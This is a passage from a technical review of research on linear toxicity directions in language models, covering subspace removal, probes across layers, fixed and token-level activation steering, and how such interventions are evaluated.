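GloSS cut toxicity by 38% to 54%, while removing a random subspace had almost no effect. This comparison is much better evidence than Lee and colleagues' subtraction test that the particular directions matter. GloSS also raised perplexity by 5% to 18%, a smaller increase than with ProFS in all six models.

It is less clear whether sharing a subspace across layers helps. GloSS beat ProFS by 0.05 or more in three models but by 0.015 or less in the others. The methods also differ in that only GloSS filters its directions with a list of bad words. Without that filter, GloSS did worse than ProFS in four of the six models. On a second set of prompts, it beat ProFS in three models and did worse in three. Most of GloSS's advantage may therefore come from the word list.

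The list also determines what kind of toxicity the subspace covers. In five of the six models, the subspace's first direction corresponds mainly to either swear words or sexual terms, and the second often corresponds to the other category. In one published example, the prompt is "Get your head out of your...". The unedited Qwen3-14B completes it with a crude word, while the edited model writes "your posterior and get to work!" The Detoxify score falls from 0.855 to 0.011, although both completions make the same insult.

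### Directions that change with depth

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, reach a different conclusion about layers. They trained logistic probes on the last token's representation at many layers of Llama-3.1-8B, using text that people had labelled for toxicity. Most pairs of probes from different layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5. Probes from neighbouring layers were moderately similar, those from early layers differed most, and those from late layers were more alike. They infer that the toxic direction rotates across layers, so no single direction describes toxicity at every depth.

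They used these probes to make models unlearn toxicity, which means fine-tuning them to lose an unwanted behaviour. For each toxic text, training reduces the sum

(h₁·w₁)² + … + (h₉·w₉)²

where hᵢ is the text's representation at the i-th chosen layer and wᵢ is that layer's probe. The sum is zero when every representation is at right angles to its probe. A second term keeps the representations of Wikipedia text close to those of the original model. The nine layers consisted of three early, three middle and three late ones.

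Across four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, toxicity fell by 6% to 24%. Pushing representations towards a random vector, an objective that Atil and colleagues had designed for dangerous knowledge, reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%. In Llama, changing one or two layers had little effect, while changing three or more worked better on average. The choice of layers mattered almost as much as the number changed.

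These results show that targeting toxicity works better than targeting a random vector, and that using several layers works better than using one. The researchers didn't test whether nine different directions work better than one shared direction applied at nine layers. Training also didn't always change the representations as intended. In Olmo3-7B, the late layers' terms in the sum rose sharply, so representations there became more aligned with the probes, even though the model's output became less toxic.

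### Whether the findings conflict

GloSS starts from differences in MLP output, which a layer adds to the residual stream. Atil and colleagues compared the weights of probes trained on hidden representations, which combine the contributions of all earlier layers. The two studies also used different models and texts.

Probe weights can rotate between layers even when the difference between toxic and non-toxic text stays the same. In the earlier worked example, the difference of means was (2, 1) and the best linear classifier pointed along (2, −1). If another layer had the same difference of means but the correlation between the two numbers was −0.8 instead of 0.8, the best classifier would point along (2.8, 2.6). The cosine between the two classifiers would be only 0.35. A low cosine between probes may therefore reflect a change in what else varies at each layer, such as topic or style.

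Probes are also noisy. Wehner and Fritz found low similarity between probes trained on different samples for the same task, so a cosine of 0.45 between layers means little unless we know how closely two probes from the same layer agree. If two probes from the same layer had a cosine of 0.6, and their errors were independent, an observed cosine of 0.45 between layers would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.75. This correction is only a rough guide, because the errors may not be independent if all the probes were trained on the same texts. Atil and colleagues' regularisation should also have reduced the noise.

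Even a cosine of 0.4 is compatible with a substantial shared component. Suppose nine layers each have a toxic direction of length 1, and every pair has a cosine of 0.4. The first principal component, without centring, accounts for

(1 + 8 × 0.4) / 9 = 47%

of their total squared length. The other eight account for about 7% each, so capturing 75% takes six dimensions. GloSS needed between 5 and 14 dimensions to capture a similar share, although its candidates included several directions per layer. If all the toxic directions it selected had been nearly identical, one dimension would have been enough.

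The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find greater similarity in later layers. Atil and colleagues find the most variation in early layers, but GloSS largely excludes directions from those layers because they don't correspond to swear words. Some toxic directions may persist through the middle and late layers, while others are specific to particular depths. Researchers could test this by computing the difference of means and training a probe at every layer of the same model, using the same texts, and then repeating both with new samples.

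Attempts to find the layers most responsible for toxicity also give varied results. Beniwal and Singh (2026), in *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, introduce Meow2X, which scores a layer by adding up the absolute differences between its average activations on toxic and neutral prompts. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the strongest differences were in the early MLP layers. A second, gradient-based method pointed to early layers in TinyLlama but to layers 19 to 23 in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Beniwal and Singh conclude that the location varies by model. However, a layer with larger activations overall can get a higher Meow2X score without being more specific to toxicity. The Qwen result also used ParaDetox, whose pairs differ by only a few words, and early layers would respond to a changed word whatever it meant.

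### Fifty-five kinds of harmful request

If toxicity has several directions, they might still lie close together. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, tested this for harmful requests, a broader category that includes racial hate, scams and weapons. They trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the output of the attention heads. One dimension accounted for at least 95% of the probes' total squared length at every layer except the second to last.

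If the 55 vectors were equally long, this would require an average cosine of about 0.95, which is surprisingly high for topics as different as racial hate and tax advice. The design of the experiment may explain it. Each probe was trained on only ten harmful prompts and ten harmless ones from Alpaca, apparently the same ten each time. Suppose the average representations of the harmful categories (h₁, h₂, and so on) and of the Alpaca prompts (a) were equally long and at right angles to one another, so that the categories had nothing in common. The differences hⱼ − a and hₖ − a for any two categories would still have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a. Any wording or sentence structure that the harmful prompts share would raise the cosine further. The single dimension could therefore reflect the difference between the two datasets as easily as the difference between harmful and safe text.

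Other results in the study weaken the case for a single harm direction. After Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the representations, new probes were almost as accurate, averaging 87% instead of 90%. When they grouped the 55 directions automatically by similarity, the groups matched the broader categories of harm no better than chance. On new datasets, average accuracy fell to 65%. The probe for racial and ethnic hate at layer 19 gave its highest scores to words such as "quantify", "wants" and "within", which have no obvious connection with hate.

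Pushing representations away from the dominant direction raised the share of safe answers to jailbreak prompts from 89% to as much as 100%. Removing the component along that direction, or removing the entire subspace, raised the share only to 91%. That might mean harmful answers depend on information outside the subspace, but the small improvement is hard to interpret because so few answers were unsafe to begin with.

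### What lies at the non-toxic end

A non-toxic direction might point towards civil language or only away from toxic language. One way to check is to reverse a toxic vector and see which vocabulary tokens it maps to. Duan and colleagues did this for GPT-2, and *Projecting Out the Malice* also reports it for Qwen3-0.6B. The table includes vectors from both ends of the probe's scale, and those most opposed to the probe are sometimes called anti-toxic.

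| Vector | Top words | Top words when reversed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 toxicity probe | Swear words | "medium" and fragments such as "onding" |
| GPT-2 neuron 770, layer 19 (toxic) | Swear words, "garbage" | "GMT", "Uri", fragments |
| Qwen3 toxicity probe | Swear words | "BorderStyle", "beating", fragments |
| GPT-2 neuron 1882, layer 10 (anti-toxic) | "stabilized", "helps", "breaks" | Swear words, "nonsense" |
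| GPT-2 neuron 1307, layer 11 (anti-toxic) | "follow", "participant", fragments | "damn", "kidding", "darn" |
| Qwen3 neuron 2198, layer 22 (anti-toxic) | "heed", "stable", "categoryName" | Swear words |

The reversed toxic vectors promote fragments of words and computer code, but no polite words such as "please" or "thanks". One would expect this if the non-toxic end meant only the absence of toxicity, because non-toxic comments can be about anything and so have no characteristic vocabulary for a probe to find.

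The anti-toxic vectors appear to work against toxicity, but they are only weak evidence for a concept of civility. Yang and colleagues found them in all four of their models, and the examples they give promote swear words when reversed. Duan and colleagues found that multiplying the positive activations of such vectors by ten made GPT-2's output less toxic, though they didn't check whether the text remained fluent. The vectors' top words, such as "participant" and "categoryName", are mostly unrelated to manners, although "stabilized", "helps" and "heed" sound calm. The simpler explanation is that these vectors make swear words less likely without favouring any polite alternative.

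How strongly a neuron can add the reverse of its value vector depends on the model. In GPT-2, the activation function never falls below about −0.17, so each neuron's reversed contribution is small. Many small contributions can still add up, and Yang and colleagues found that 87% of GPT-2's neurons had negative average activations. Newer models such as Qwen3 and Llama calculate the activation as a product of two terms, one of which can be positive or negative and has no fixed limit. A neuron labelled toxic or anti-toxic because of its value vector can therefore strongly promote swear words on one text and strongly suppress them on another.

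Whether a vector is labeled toxic may also depend on the kind of toxicity. Yang and colleagues projected GPT-2's value vectors onto three toxic singular vectors instead of one probe and found that most value vectors had mixed alignments, so a vector could be toxic on one axis and anti-toxic on another.

Lee and colleagues pushed GPT-2 away from toxicity by subtracting neuron 770's vector. After "You are such a piece of", GPT-2 would normally write a swear word, with "work" as its second choice. With the vector subtracted, it wrote "work". After "So I'm starting to think she's full of", it wrote "it", again its original second choice. In both examples, the push lowered the swear word's score enough for the next candidate to replace it, but didn't make the model more courteous.

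ProFS's model of representations can't settle the matter because it has no term for civility. If non-toxic texts did contain a polite component, Kqᵢ, the difference within a pair would include Tfᵢ − Kqᵢ. The decomposition would then merge rudeness and politeness into a single axis if they varied together. Most of the non-toxic texts in these pairs continue Wikipedia sentences, so the axis might also run from swearing to encyclopedic prose. That would fit the fact that some of Qwen3's layers produced formal words such as "ratified" and "Historic".

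A better test would use rude, neutral and polite versions of the same message. Polite versions should project further towards the non-toxic end than neutral ones if the direction encodes civility, and about equally far if it encodes only the absence of toxicity. Researchers would have to extract the direction from rude and neutral texts alone, because including polite texts would build politeness into it.

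## Steering with a fixed direction

If pushing a model's representations along a direction changes how toxic its output is, the direction has a causal effect on what the model writes, which classification tests cannot show. Experiments with fixed directions have usually lowered toxicity scores, often by about half, but made the text somewhat less fluent. Showing that the text became less toxic in substance is harder, because a push can also lower the score by making the text incoherent or by suppressing only the words that the scorer detects. Studies of other behaviours have also found that a direction can detect a behaviour perfectly and still fail to change it.

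### Adding and removing

Let h be a representation, v a non-toxic direction and u the same direction scaled to length 1. Researchers steer either by adding the direction or by removing the component along it:

addition: h′ = h + αv

removal: h′ = h − (h·u)u

The number α is the steering strength. Addition moves every representation by the same amount, whether or not the text is toxic. Removal moves each representation just far enough to bring its projection onto the direction to zero, so it also pulls back representations that were already on the non-toxic side.

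Adding the direction tests whether a push along it is enough to make the output less toxic, while removing the component along it tests whether the model's output depends on that component. One operation can work when the other doesn't. For example, Duan and colleagues found that amplifying GPT-2's toxic value vectors raised toxicity, but suppressing them had little effect.

### Strength, layer and attention head

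Studies measure steering strength in different units, so a strength of 1 can be a much larger push in one study than in another. *DESTEIN* (Li and colleagues) uses multiples of the difference of means. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the difference of means by the standard deviation of the attention head's output along that direction. Even in the same units, the strength needed differs between models. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) needed a strength of 15 for Gemma 2, 5 for Qwen 2.5 and 1 for Llama 3.2.

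The vector's length also matters. Im and Li point out that a classifier's weight vector can point in roughly the right direction but be much shorter than the distance between the classes. A study that adds such vectors without rescaling them is therefore comparing their lengths as well as their directions.

The choice of layer determines how much of the model processes the push. For a small push, the scores of the next words change by approximately

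αJv

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the word scores with respect to h. At the last layer, J is roughly the matrix of vocabulary vectors, so the push works like a fixed bonus or penalty for each word, as in Lee and colleagues' subtraction test. At earlier layers J depends on the text, and the same push can favour different words in different sentences.

Some methods steer attention heads instead of the residual stream. A layer stacks the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by a matrix W. If researchers add a fixed vector zᵢ to the output of each head i, the residual stream changes by

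αW[z₁; z₂; …; zₙ]

which is again a fixed vector. Choosing heads, or giving them different weights, is therefore a way of building one direction per layer. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* goes down to single dimensions: *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that within one head's output some dimensions help steering and others hurt it.

### Controls

Any large enough push disrupts a model, so researchers need to compare a direction with random directions of the same length. A direction trained on shuffled labels is a useful second control because it comes from the same texts and procedure. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) used both controls to test a difference-of-means direction that makes Llama-3.1-70B solve maths problems by reasoning instead of code. Average tool use was 0.235 with that direction, 1.680 with a random direction and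 1.755 with the shuffled-label one.

Another check is whether pushing against the non-toxic direction raises toxicity, if pushing along it lowers toxicity. *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports a case that fails this check, although toxicity there means that a protein is poisonous. Adding the toxicity direction and removing it both led to fewer toxic proteins and lower sequence quality, which the researchers attribute to general disruption of the model. In *From Directions to Cones*, Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025) also require the effect to grow steadily with the strength of the push.

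To measure fluency, some studies report the steered model's perplexity on Wikipedia text, and others report a second model's perplexity on the steered output, which shows how unusual that output is. Neither measure is very informative without an estimate of its noise. In Beniwal and Singh's experiments on ParaDetox, Gemma-2B's perplexity before any intervention was 18.11, 12.86 or 8.14, depending on which method they were about to test, so a change of a few points after an intervention could be chance.

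General ability needs its own test, often MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. Comparing methods at a single strength is also unfair, because the one that pushes harder will usually reduce toxicity more and do more damage. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, solve this by fixing the side effect. They measure how much steering changes the model's next-word probabilities on neutral sentences:

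K = average of Σ p₀(w) ln(p₀(w) / p₁(w))

Here p₀(w) and p₁(w) are the probabilities of word w without and with steering, and the average is over the neutral sentences. They then compare all directions at the same K.

Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, instead try many strengths and plot toxicity against perplexity. With Gemma-3 4B and Qwen-3 1.7B, a constant push along the difference of means gave higher perplexity at a given level of toxicity than methods that push only when needed. They explain that a constant push also shifts neurons that carry no information about toxicity or are already in a non-toxic state. In the earlier worked example, adding (2, 1) to every text also moves the non-toxic mean to (4, 2), as far from its original position as the toxic mean was.

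### DESTEIN

DESTEIN, from 2024, is an early example of a fixed push applied across a whole model. Li and colleagues weight each attention head's difference of means, z, by the accuracy p of a linear probe trained on that head's output:

h′ = h + pαz

A head that separates toxic from non-toxic text well therefore gets a stronger push.

They tested the method on RealToxicityPrompts, using equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic prompts and generating 25 continuations per prompt. The table gives results before and after steering. Maximum toxicity is the highest Perspective score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over prompts. They measured the perplexity of the output with a slightly larger model from the same family.

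| Model | Maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.557 → 0.203 | 56.7% → 6.1% | 27.3 → 37.8 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.560 → 0.322 | 59.0% → 16.0% | 18.1 → 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.539 → 0.296 | 55.0% → 17.0% | 17.7 → 29.2 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.622 → 0.437 | 66.1% → 38.2% | 16.1 → 33.3 |
| MPT-7B | 0.506 → 0.291 | 50.0% → 15.7% | 14.0 → 17.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.543 → 0.353 | 56.0% → 19.0% | 17.0 → 20.3 |

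DESTEIN reduced maximum toxicity by between 30% and 64%. The best competing method on GPT-2 Large, DExperts, which combines the model with two fine-tuned ones, had a maximum toxicity of 0.270 and a perplexity of 74.4. DESTEIN increased generation time by 14%, compared with 246% for DExperts.

Steering lowered Llama 2 13B's MMLU accuracy from 55.7% to 53.0%, though Li and colleagues describe the model's abilities as intact. Guessing gives 25%, so the drop is about 9% of the model's score above chance. Fine-tuning the same model on non-toxic text lowered accuracy just as much and reduced toxicity less.

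The weights that distinguish the method had almost no effect. On a smaller set of 100 prompts, removing them raised maximum toxicity from 0.203 to 0.207 and left perplexity unchanged. This is expected because probe accuracies mostly lie between 0.5 and 1, so the weights differ by at most a factor of two. A head that can't separate the classes is also likely to have a small difference of means, so its steering effect is already weak without the weights.

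The source of the pairs seemed to matter much more. When Li and colleagues took them from ParaDetox instead of GPT-2's own output, maximum toxicity was 0.327. But perplexity was also lower, at 32.1 instead of 39.4, which suggests weaker steering. ParaDetox pairs differ by only one or two edits, so their representations are probably closer together and their difference of means shorter. The ParaDetox vector would then steer less at the same α, even if its direction were equally good. Comparing the two sources at equal perplexity would show whether the ParaDetox direction is worse.

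Li and colleagues' main experiments include no random vectors, so they don't show how much of the drop in toxicity would come from adding any vector of the same size. Perplexity rose only moderately in most models, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

In one version of CausalDetox, Wang, Chen and colleagues also steer with a fixed direction but choose the heads differently. They argue that probe accuracy finds heads that correlate with toxicity, so they look for heads that cause it. Their criterion is the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the chance that the text would be toxic if a feature were present and not toxic if it were absent. The two outcomes can't both be observed for the same text, so they estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts the toxicity label from a head's output and 32 numbers summarising what all the heads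 share, such as topic and style.

The resulting score is higher for heads whose output explains much of the variation in the label once the shared factors are included. It measures detection more carefully than accuracy does, but it comes from labelled texts and not from interventions on the model, so it is not direct evidence that a head produces toxic text. The researchers don't claim full causal identification, and they check their choice by masking heads. Their framework, which also includes adaptive steering and fine-tuning, reduced toxicity by up to 5.34% more than competing methods.

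### Steering with sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder provides a ready-made direction for each of its features. Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, looked for toxic features in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B by feeding the models a list of profane and derogatory terms. They kept the features that activated most strongly and discarded irrelevant ones by hand, leaving three to eight per layer.

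They tried two fixed interventions. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero, which removes its contribution wherever it was active. Constant steering subtracts the feature's direction f from every token's representation:

h′ = h − smf

Here m is the highest activation of the feature on the autoencoder's training data and s is a strength between 0.5 and 2.5. Ablation lowered Detoxify scores on the challenge prompts by about 0.14 in GPT-2 and 0.05 to 0.08 in Gemma. Constant steering lowered toxicity much more. In GPT-2, one feature at layer 5 brought it close to zero at strengths of 2 and above, and in Gemma it fell to 0.11 at a strength of 2.5.

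GPT-2's result is worth little because a language model rated 250 of its outputs and marked nearly all of them incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma stayed about as fluent as before. At the higher strengths, it was also less toxic than with any of the competing methods, including ProFS and preference training. The comparison favours steering somewhat, since Goyal and colleagues report the feature that worked best for each layer. They suggest that Gemma's size or its different type of autoencoder may explain why it stayed fluent when steered.

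GPT-2's scores on seven standard benchmarks hardly changed at the same steering strengths that ruined its writing. The largest drop was about 6%. Stable benchmark scores therefore don't show that a steered model still writes well, and its output has to be read too. Goyal and colleagues take the stable scores as a sign that the model kept its knowledge. The scores may also have held steady because these benchmarks only require a model to rate given answers rather than write text, and because a model as small as GPT-2 scores close to chance on several of them.

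Larger autoencoders worked less well. Gemma's toxicity after steering was 0.062 higher on average with 65,000 features than with 16,000. A larger autoencoder tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so subtracting one of them leaves the others in place. Subtracting the sum of all the toxic features in a layer shrank the gap to 0.01. This fits the evidence from weights that toxicity has several related directions, and that a useful single direction is a mixture of them.

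### The failure on ToxiGen

Yu and colleagues tried to find a toxicity direction using a difference of means on ToxiGen, but the resulting direction did not work. They were extending a method from their main work, which is on truth. There, removing a single direction from five chat models' representations changed the models' answers to simple factual statements in at least 98.6% of cases.

Removing the difference-of-means direction stopped the model from refusing outright, but the model still declined to produce toxic output. A second direction, computed from the difference in activations between a model that writes toxic text and one that doesn't, made the output unintelligible. Without a valid single direction, the researchers couldn't create the training targets for their next step, a search for several directions at once. They conclude that better methods for finding a toxicity direction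 are needed, and don't claim that no such direction exists.

The result has other possible explanations. The experiment tested whether a chat model would stop refusing, and a model could lose the component that marks a statement as toxic but still refuse for other reasons. The weaker refusals suggest that the direction overlaps with whatever triggers them. If toxicity has several directions, the remaining ones could have been enough for the model to recognise what it was being asked to write.

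The method may also have caused the failure. Yu and colleagues removed the direction at every layer, although a direction from one layer may not match toxicity at another, and they report no test of adding it. Their search also failed for sentiment, even though earlier researchers had found a linear direction for it and Sadeghi and Becker later used the difference of means to steer sentiment in three models. The failure on ToxiGen is therefore weak evidence against a linear direction for toxicity, but it does show that a difference of means from a respected dataset does not necessarily control the model's behavior.

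### Why a good detector can be a poor control

One reason is familiar from the worked example: the best classifier corrects for unrelated variation, which makes it a poor direction to push in. Sadeghi and Becker tested this idea in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with a family of directions that runs from the best classifier to the difference of means d:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹d

Σ is the covariance within the classes, I is the identity matrix, and a larger λ weakens the correction. In the worked example, λ = 0 gives the classifier's direction, (2, −1), and a very large λ gives the difference of means, (2, 1). With λ = 1, the direction is (8, 1). Classifying with it gets 83.2% of texts right, which is between the accuracies of the other two directions, and steering with it no longer pushes the second number the wrong way.

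For truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering direction was closer to the difference of means than the best probe was in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means with the same side effect, but this advantage shrank or vanished when the researchers used matched texts for probing and steering.

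Steering with a direction can also fail because later layers don't use it. A probe detects toxicity from the projection w·h, but the effect of a push depends on Jv. If one number in the representation matched toxicity exactly but nothing downstream used it, a probe on that number would have an AUROC of 1, but pushing it would do nothing because Jv would be zero. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) tests restricting probes to the directions with the largest downstream effect. The restricted probes steered much better, often about as well as the difference of means, while their median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

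In experiments on other behaviours, some probe directions detected the behaviour much better than they steered it. In the tool-use study, a linear probe with an AUROC of 1.000 lowered average tool use only to 1.235, while a difference-of-means vector of the same length lowered it to 0.235. For hallucinations, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that steering along probe directions corrected 0% of errors. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a probe direction for giving in to a user's pressure that performed significantly better than chance, but removing it changed nothing. That probe was weak, so it may be a poor estimate of a direction the model does use. This explanation is less likely for the tool-use probe, given its AUROC of 1.000.

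### Perfect detection without control

Galeone and colleagues examine the gap most directly, for hallucination and output format. They asked Gemma 2-2B questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. The model should decline to answer when the place is invented, but it usually made something up.

From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated real from invented names with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference of means separated them equally well, but adding that direction made the model refuse less often. A sparse autoencoder feature responds to unknown names, but amplifying it by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged. The researchers trace the problem to the detection direction's effect on the output, where it lowers the scores of words such as "fictional" and raises the score of "The", a typical start to an invented answer.

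The results were different for output format. Without steering, the model always wrapped JSON data in a code fence. Subtracting the vocabulary vector for a fence from the one for an opening brace gave a direction that separated fenced from unfenced output. Adding this direction removed the fence in every test, while none of 100 random directions of equal length had any effect.

To measure the gap, Galeone and colleagues built two more directions from vocabulary vectors. Their detection direction is the average vector of five cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", minus that of five confident ones. Their refusal direction is calculated the same way from four refusing and four compliant words. The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, and it stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. They regard this small positive value as a stable property of language models.

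A simpler explanation is that the word lists overlap. "I" is on the positive side of both directions and "The" on the negative side of both, while "It" is on opposite sides. If all the word vectors were equally long and at right angles, the cosine would be

(0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11

This is only a rough guide, because real word vectors are not at right angles. But it would explain why the value is similar across models and why instruction tuning hardly changes it.

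Steering with the detection direction still increased refusals, despite the low cosine. In a test with 20 invented names, the model refused 60% without steering, 85% with the detection direction and 80% with the part of the refusal direction at right angles to it. The researchers then rotated the detection direction by 15 degrees towards refusal. On new questions about plausible but invented facts, refusals rose from 13% to 60%, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. They compared the rotated direction only with no steering on this test, so the rotation itself may have contributed little.

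Galeone and colleagues rightly warn against using the cosine between the detecting and controlling directions to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. For output format, a detector built from activations is almost at right angles to the direction that controls the fence, yet format is easy to steer. The two hallucination detectors, one built from activations and one from vocabulary, have a cosine of only 0.11, so there is no single detection direction to compare. And Llama 3.2, with a cosine of 0.20, refused all the invented names without help. Format and hallucination differed in how well the controlling direction also worked as a detector, with an AUROC of about 1 for format and 0.7 for hallucination.

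Toxicity may lie between these cases. Swearing resembles output format because it is largely a choice of certain words, and those words also dominate the texts researchers use to extract the direction. This would explain why the difference of means steers toxicity fairly well, and why Yang and colleagues' direction from ten words achieved most of what a probe did. Veiled stereotypes have no such vocabulary, so a direction that detects them might not prevent them any better than the hallucination detector prevented invented answers.

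### Separating detection from generation

Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues, in *Redefining Experts*, argue that many methods suppress the parts of a model that recognise toxicity along with those that produce it. Their method, EigenShift, therefore edits only the matrix W that turns the final representation into word scores. Singular value decomposition splits it into components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

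Each vᵢ is a direction in the final representation, and uᵢ gives the words it promotes or suppresses. The researchers let the model write text, use a classifier to find the toxic words, and take the representations h from which the model chose them. They select the components whose average projection vᵢ·h is highest before toxic words relative to non-toxic ones, and multiply their σᵢ by α < 1.

This amounts to partial removal of fixed directions at the last layer, since the new word scores are

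W′h = W(h − (1 − α) Σ (vᵢ·h)vᵢ)

where the sum runs over the selected components. Since the sign of each vᵢ is arbitrary, a component with a strongly negative difference is as closely linked to toxicity as one with a positive difference, but the ranking passes over it.

The table compares EigenShift with AURA, the method from *Whispering Experts* that dampens neurons according to how well they detect toxicity. Each entry gives the share of toxic continuations on RealToxicityPrompts, then perplexity on Wikipedia.

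| Model | Unedited | AURA | EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.13%, 6.23 | 3.59%, 19.30 | 4.71%, 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.89%, 6.26 | 6.75%, 8.26 | 4.65%, 9.89 |
| MPT-7B | 11.13%, 6.80 | 2.83%, 7.66 | 2.33%, 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.74%, 8.99 | 2.91%, 10.29 | 3.24%, 9.33 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.80%, 22.14 | 8.10%, 20.64 | 8.01%, 21.97 |

EigenShift more than halved toxicity in the four larger models but barely changed it in GPT-2 XL. It beat AURA on both toxicity and perplexity only in MPT-7B. In the other models, the method with lower toxicity had higher perplexity, so the results don't show that selecting components by their role in generating toxic text is generally better than selecting neurons by their role in detecting it.

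Shaik and colleagues conclude that detection and generation occupy distinct subspaces of the output matrix. Their main experiments don't test this, because they measure only toxicity and perplexity after editing the matrix. For a given text, the edit doesn't change any representation before the output matrix, so a probe on those representations would detect toxicity just as well as before. But the model uses the edited matrix when it answers a question about whether a comment is toxic, so the edit could affect its answer.

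### When the direction and the scorer share their data

Lee and colleagues' probe and the Detoxify scorer were both trained on Jigsaw's labels, and other steering studies have a similar overlap. *ConVAWG* (2026), which steers models towards toxicity to create synthetic abusive dialogues, takes its directions from Civil Comments and calibrates them with Detoxify. Jigsaw used those comments in one of the competitions that supplied Detoxify's training data. The same problem affects comparisons between methods. LM-Steer, a baseline in Goyal and colleagues' study, was trained on Jigsaw data and scored with Detoxify.

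A toxicity score can improve even when the text is no less insulting, as a hypothetical example shows. Out of 100 continuations, 30 contain insults with swear words, 15 contain veiled insults, and 10 are harmless mentions of gay people. The scorer flags the swearing and the harmless mentions but misses the veiled insults, and a direction trained on the same labels has the same faults. Steering with that direction turns 20 of the crude insults into veiled ones and eliminates the harmless mentions. The number of flagged texts falls by 75%, from 40 to 10, but the number of insulting texts stays at 45.

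Goyal and colleagues checked Detoxify against Perspective on one set of steered outputs and found a correlation of 0.91. This is only weak reassurance, since both scorers reflect Jigsaw's labels. Their features came from a list of offensive terms rather than from Jigsaw, which avoids shared labels but leaves the narrower problem that the features and the scorer both respond to swear words.

The evaluation of DESTEIN is similarly circular, since Li and colleagues used Perspective both to select the toxic texts for the pairs and to grade the output. They added GPT-4 and Gemini as judges on 100 prompts. GPT-4 rated DESTEIN above four competing methods in 71% to 79% of comparisons. GPT-4 had also generated the non-toxic half of the pairs, so its ratings might have been biased towards text that resembled its own. Gemini, which was not used to make the pairs, rated DESTEIN higher about as often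 when ties are excluded.

Few of these studies use human raters, who could tell whether steering removes insults or only rephrases them. CausalDetox had two of its own authors assess output for 60 prompts without knowing which method had produced it. For a sample this small, the margin of error on a preference rate near 50% is about ±13 percentage points, which is too wide to confirm an improvement of around 5 points.

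## Methods that set the push token by token

A constant push along a direction disturbs harmless tokens and may still be too weak for the most toxic ones. Some newer methods turn the push on or off at each token and adjust its strength. They tend to lower toxicity scores more than a constant push does for the same loss of fluency, but their tests often don't make clear how much the choice of direction contributes.

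### What a constant push costs

In the earlier worked example, adding (2, 1) to every token shifts the harmless ones, yet moves a very toxic token at (−2, −1) only to the toxic average, (0, 0). Doubling the push would help with the toxic token but shift the harmless ones further.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback by varying which tokens received the push while keeping its direction and strength fixed. They built a toxicity-reducing direction from sparse autoencoder features and used it to steer Gemma 2 2B while the model answered AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions.

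| Tokens pushed | Perplexity of the answers |
|---|---|
| None | 23.0 |
| All | 41.2 |
| 80%, chosen at random | 39.9 |
| 80%, those least aligned with the non-toxic direction | 27.8 |
| 80%, chosen by the alignment of current and recent tokens | 26.5 |

Skipping the fifth of tokens that were already furthest to the non-toxic side avoided about three quarters of the rise in perplexity, while skipping a random fifth avoided very little of it. Most of the instructions in this test are harmless, so it measures the side effects of steering, not its benefit. In tests on toxicity and emotion, when only a small share of tokens could be pushed, choosing them by need changed the output two to three times as much as choosing them at random. This advantage shrank as the share grew.

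Another approach is to scale the push. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a logistic probe at each layer and use its output p, the probability that a token's representation comes from toxic text, as a multiplier. For a push αv, this gives

h′ = h + pαv

Each method could raise perplexity on Wikipedia by at most 5% and lower MMLU accuracy by at most 3%, to keep the comparison fair. A constant push cut the toxicity of Qwen 2.5 7B's output from 29.4% to 14.2%, and the scaled push cut it to 9.8%. In Gemma 2 2B, the constant push already worked well, cutting toxicity from 18.5% to 4.5%, and the scaled push cut it to 3.5%.

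They also show that a needless push can send the model off topic on a harmless prompt. They steered a model away from bananas, as an inoffensive stand-in for toxicity, and gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man and his two sons. With a constant push, the model continued with a passage about computer code, whereas with the scaled push at twice the overall strength, it continued the story.

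### How ARGRE learns its score

Xiao and colleagues presented ARGRE (Autoregressive Reward Guided Representation Editing) at NeurIPS 2025. Its push depends on a learned score, or reward, for each token. They take the final-layer representation of each text's last token, subtract the toxic representations from the non-toxic ones, and use the first principal component of the differences as the direction u. This direction then helps train the reward model.

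The training data start from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one toxic and one not. Let a and b be the representations at the same position in the non-toxic and the toxic response. ARGRE creates N points between them:

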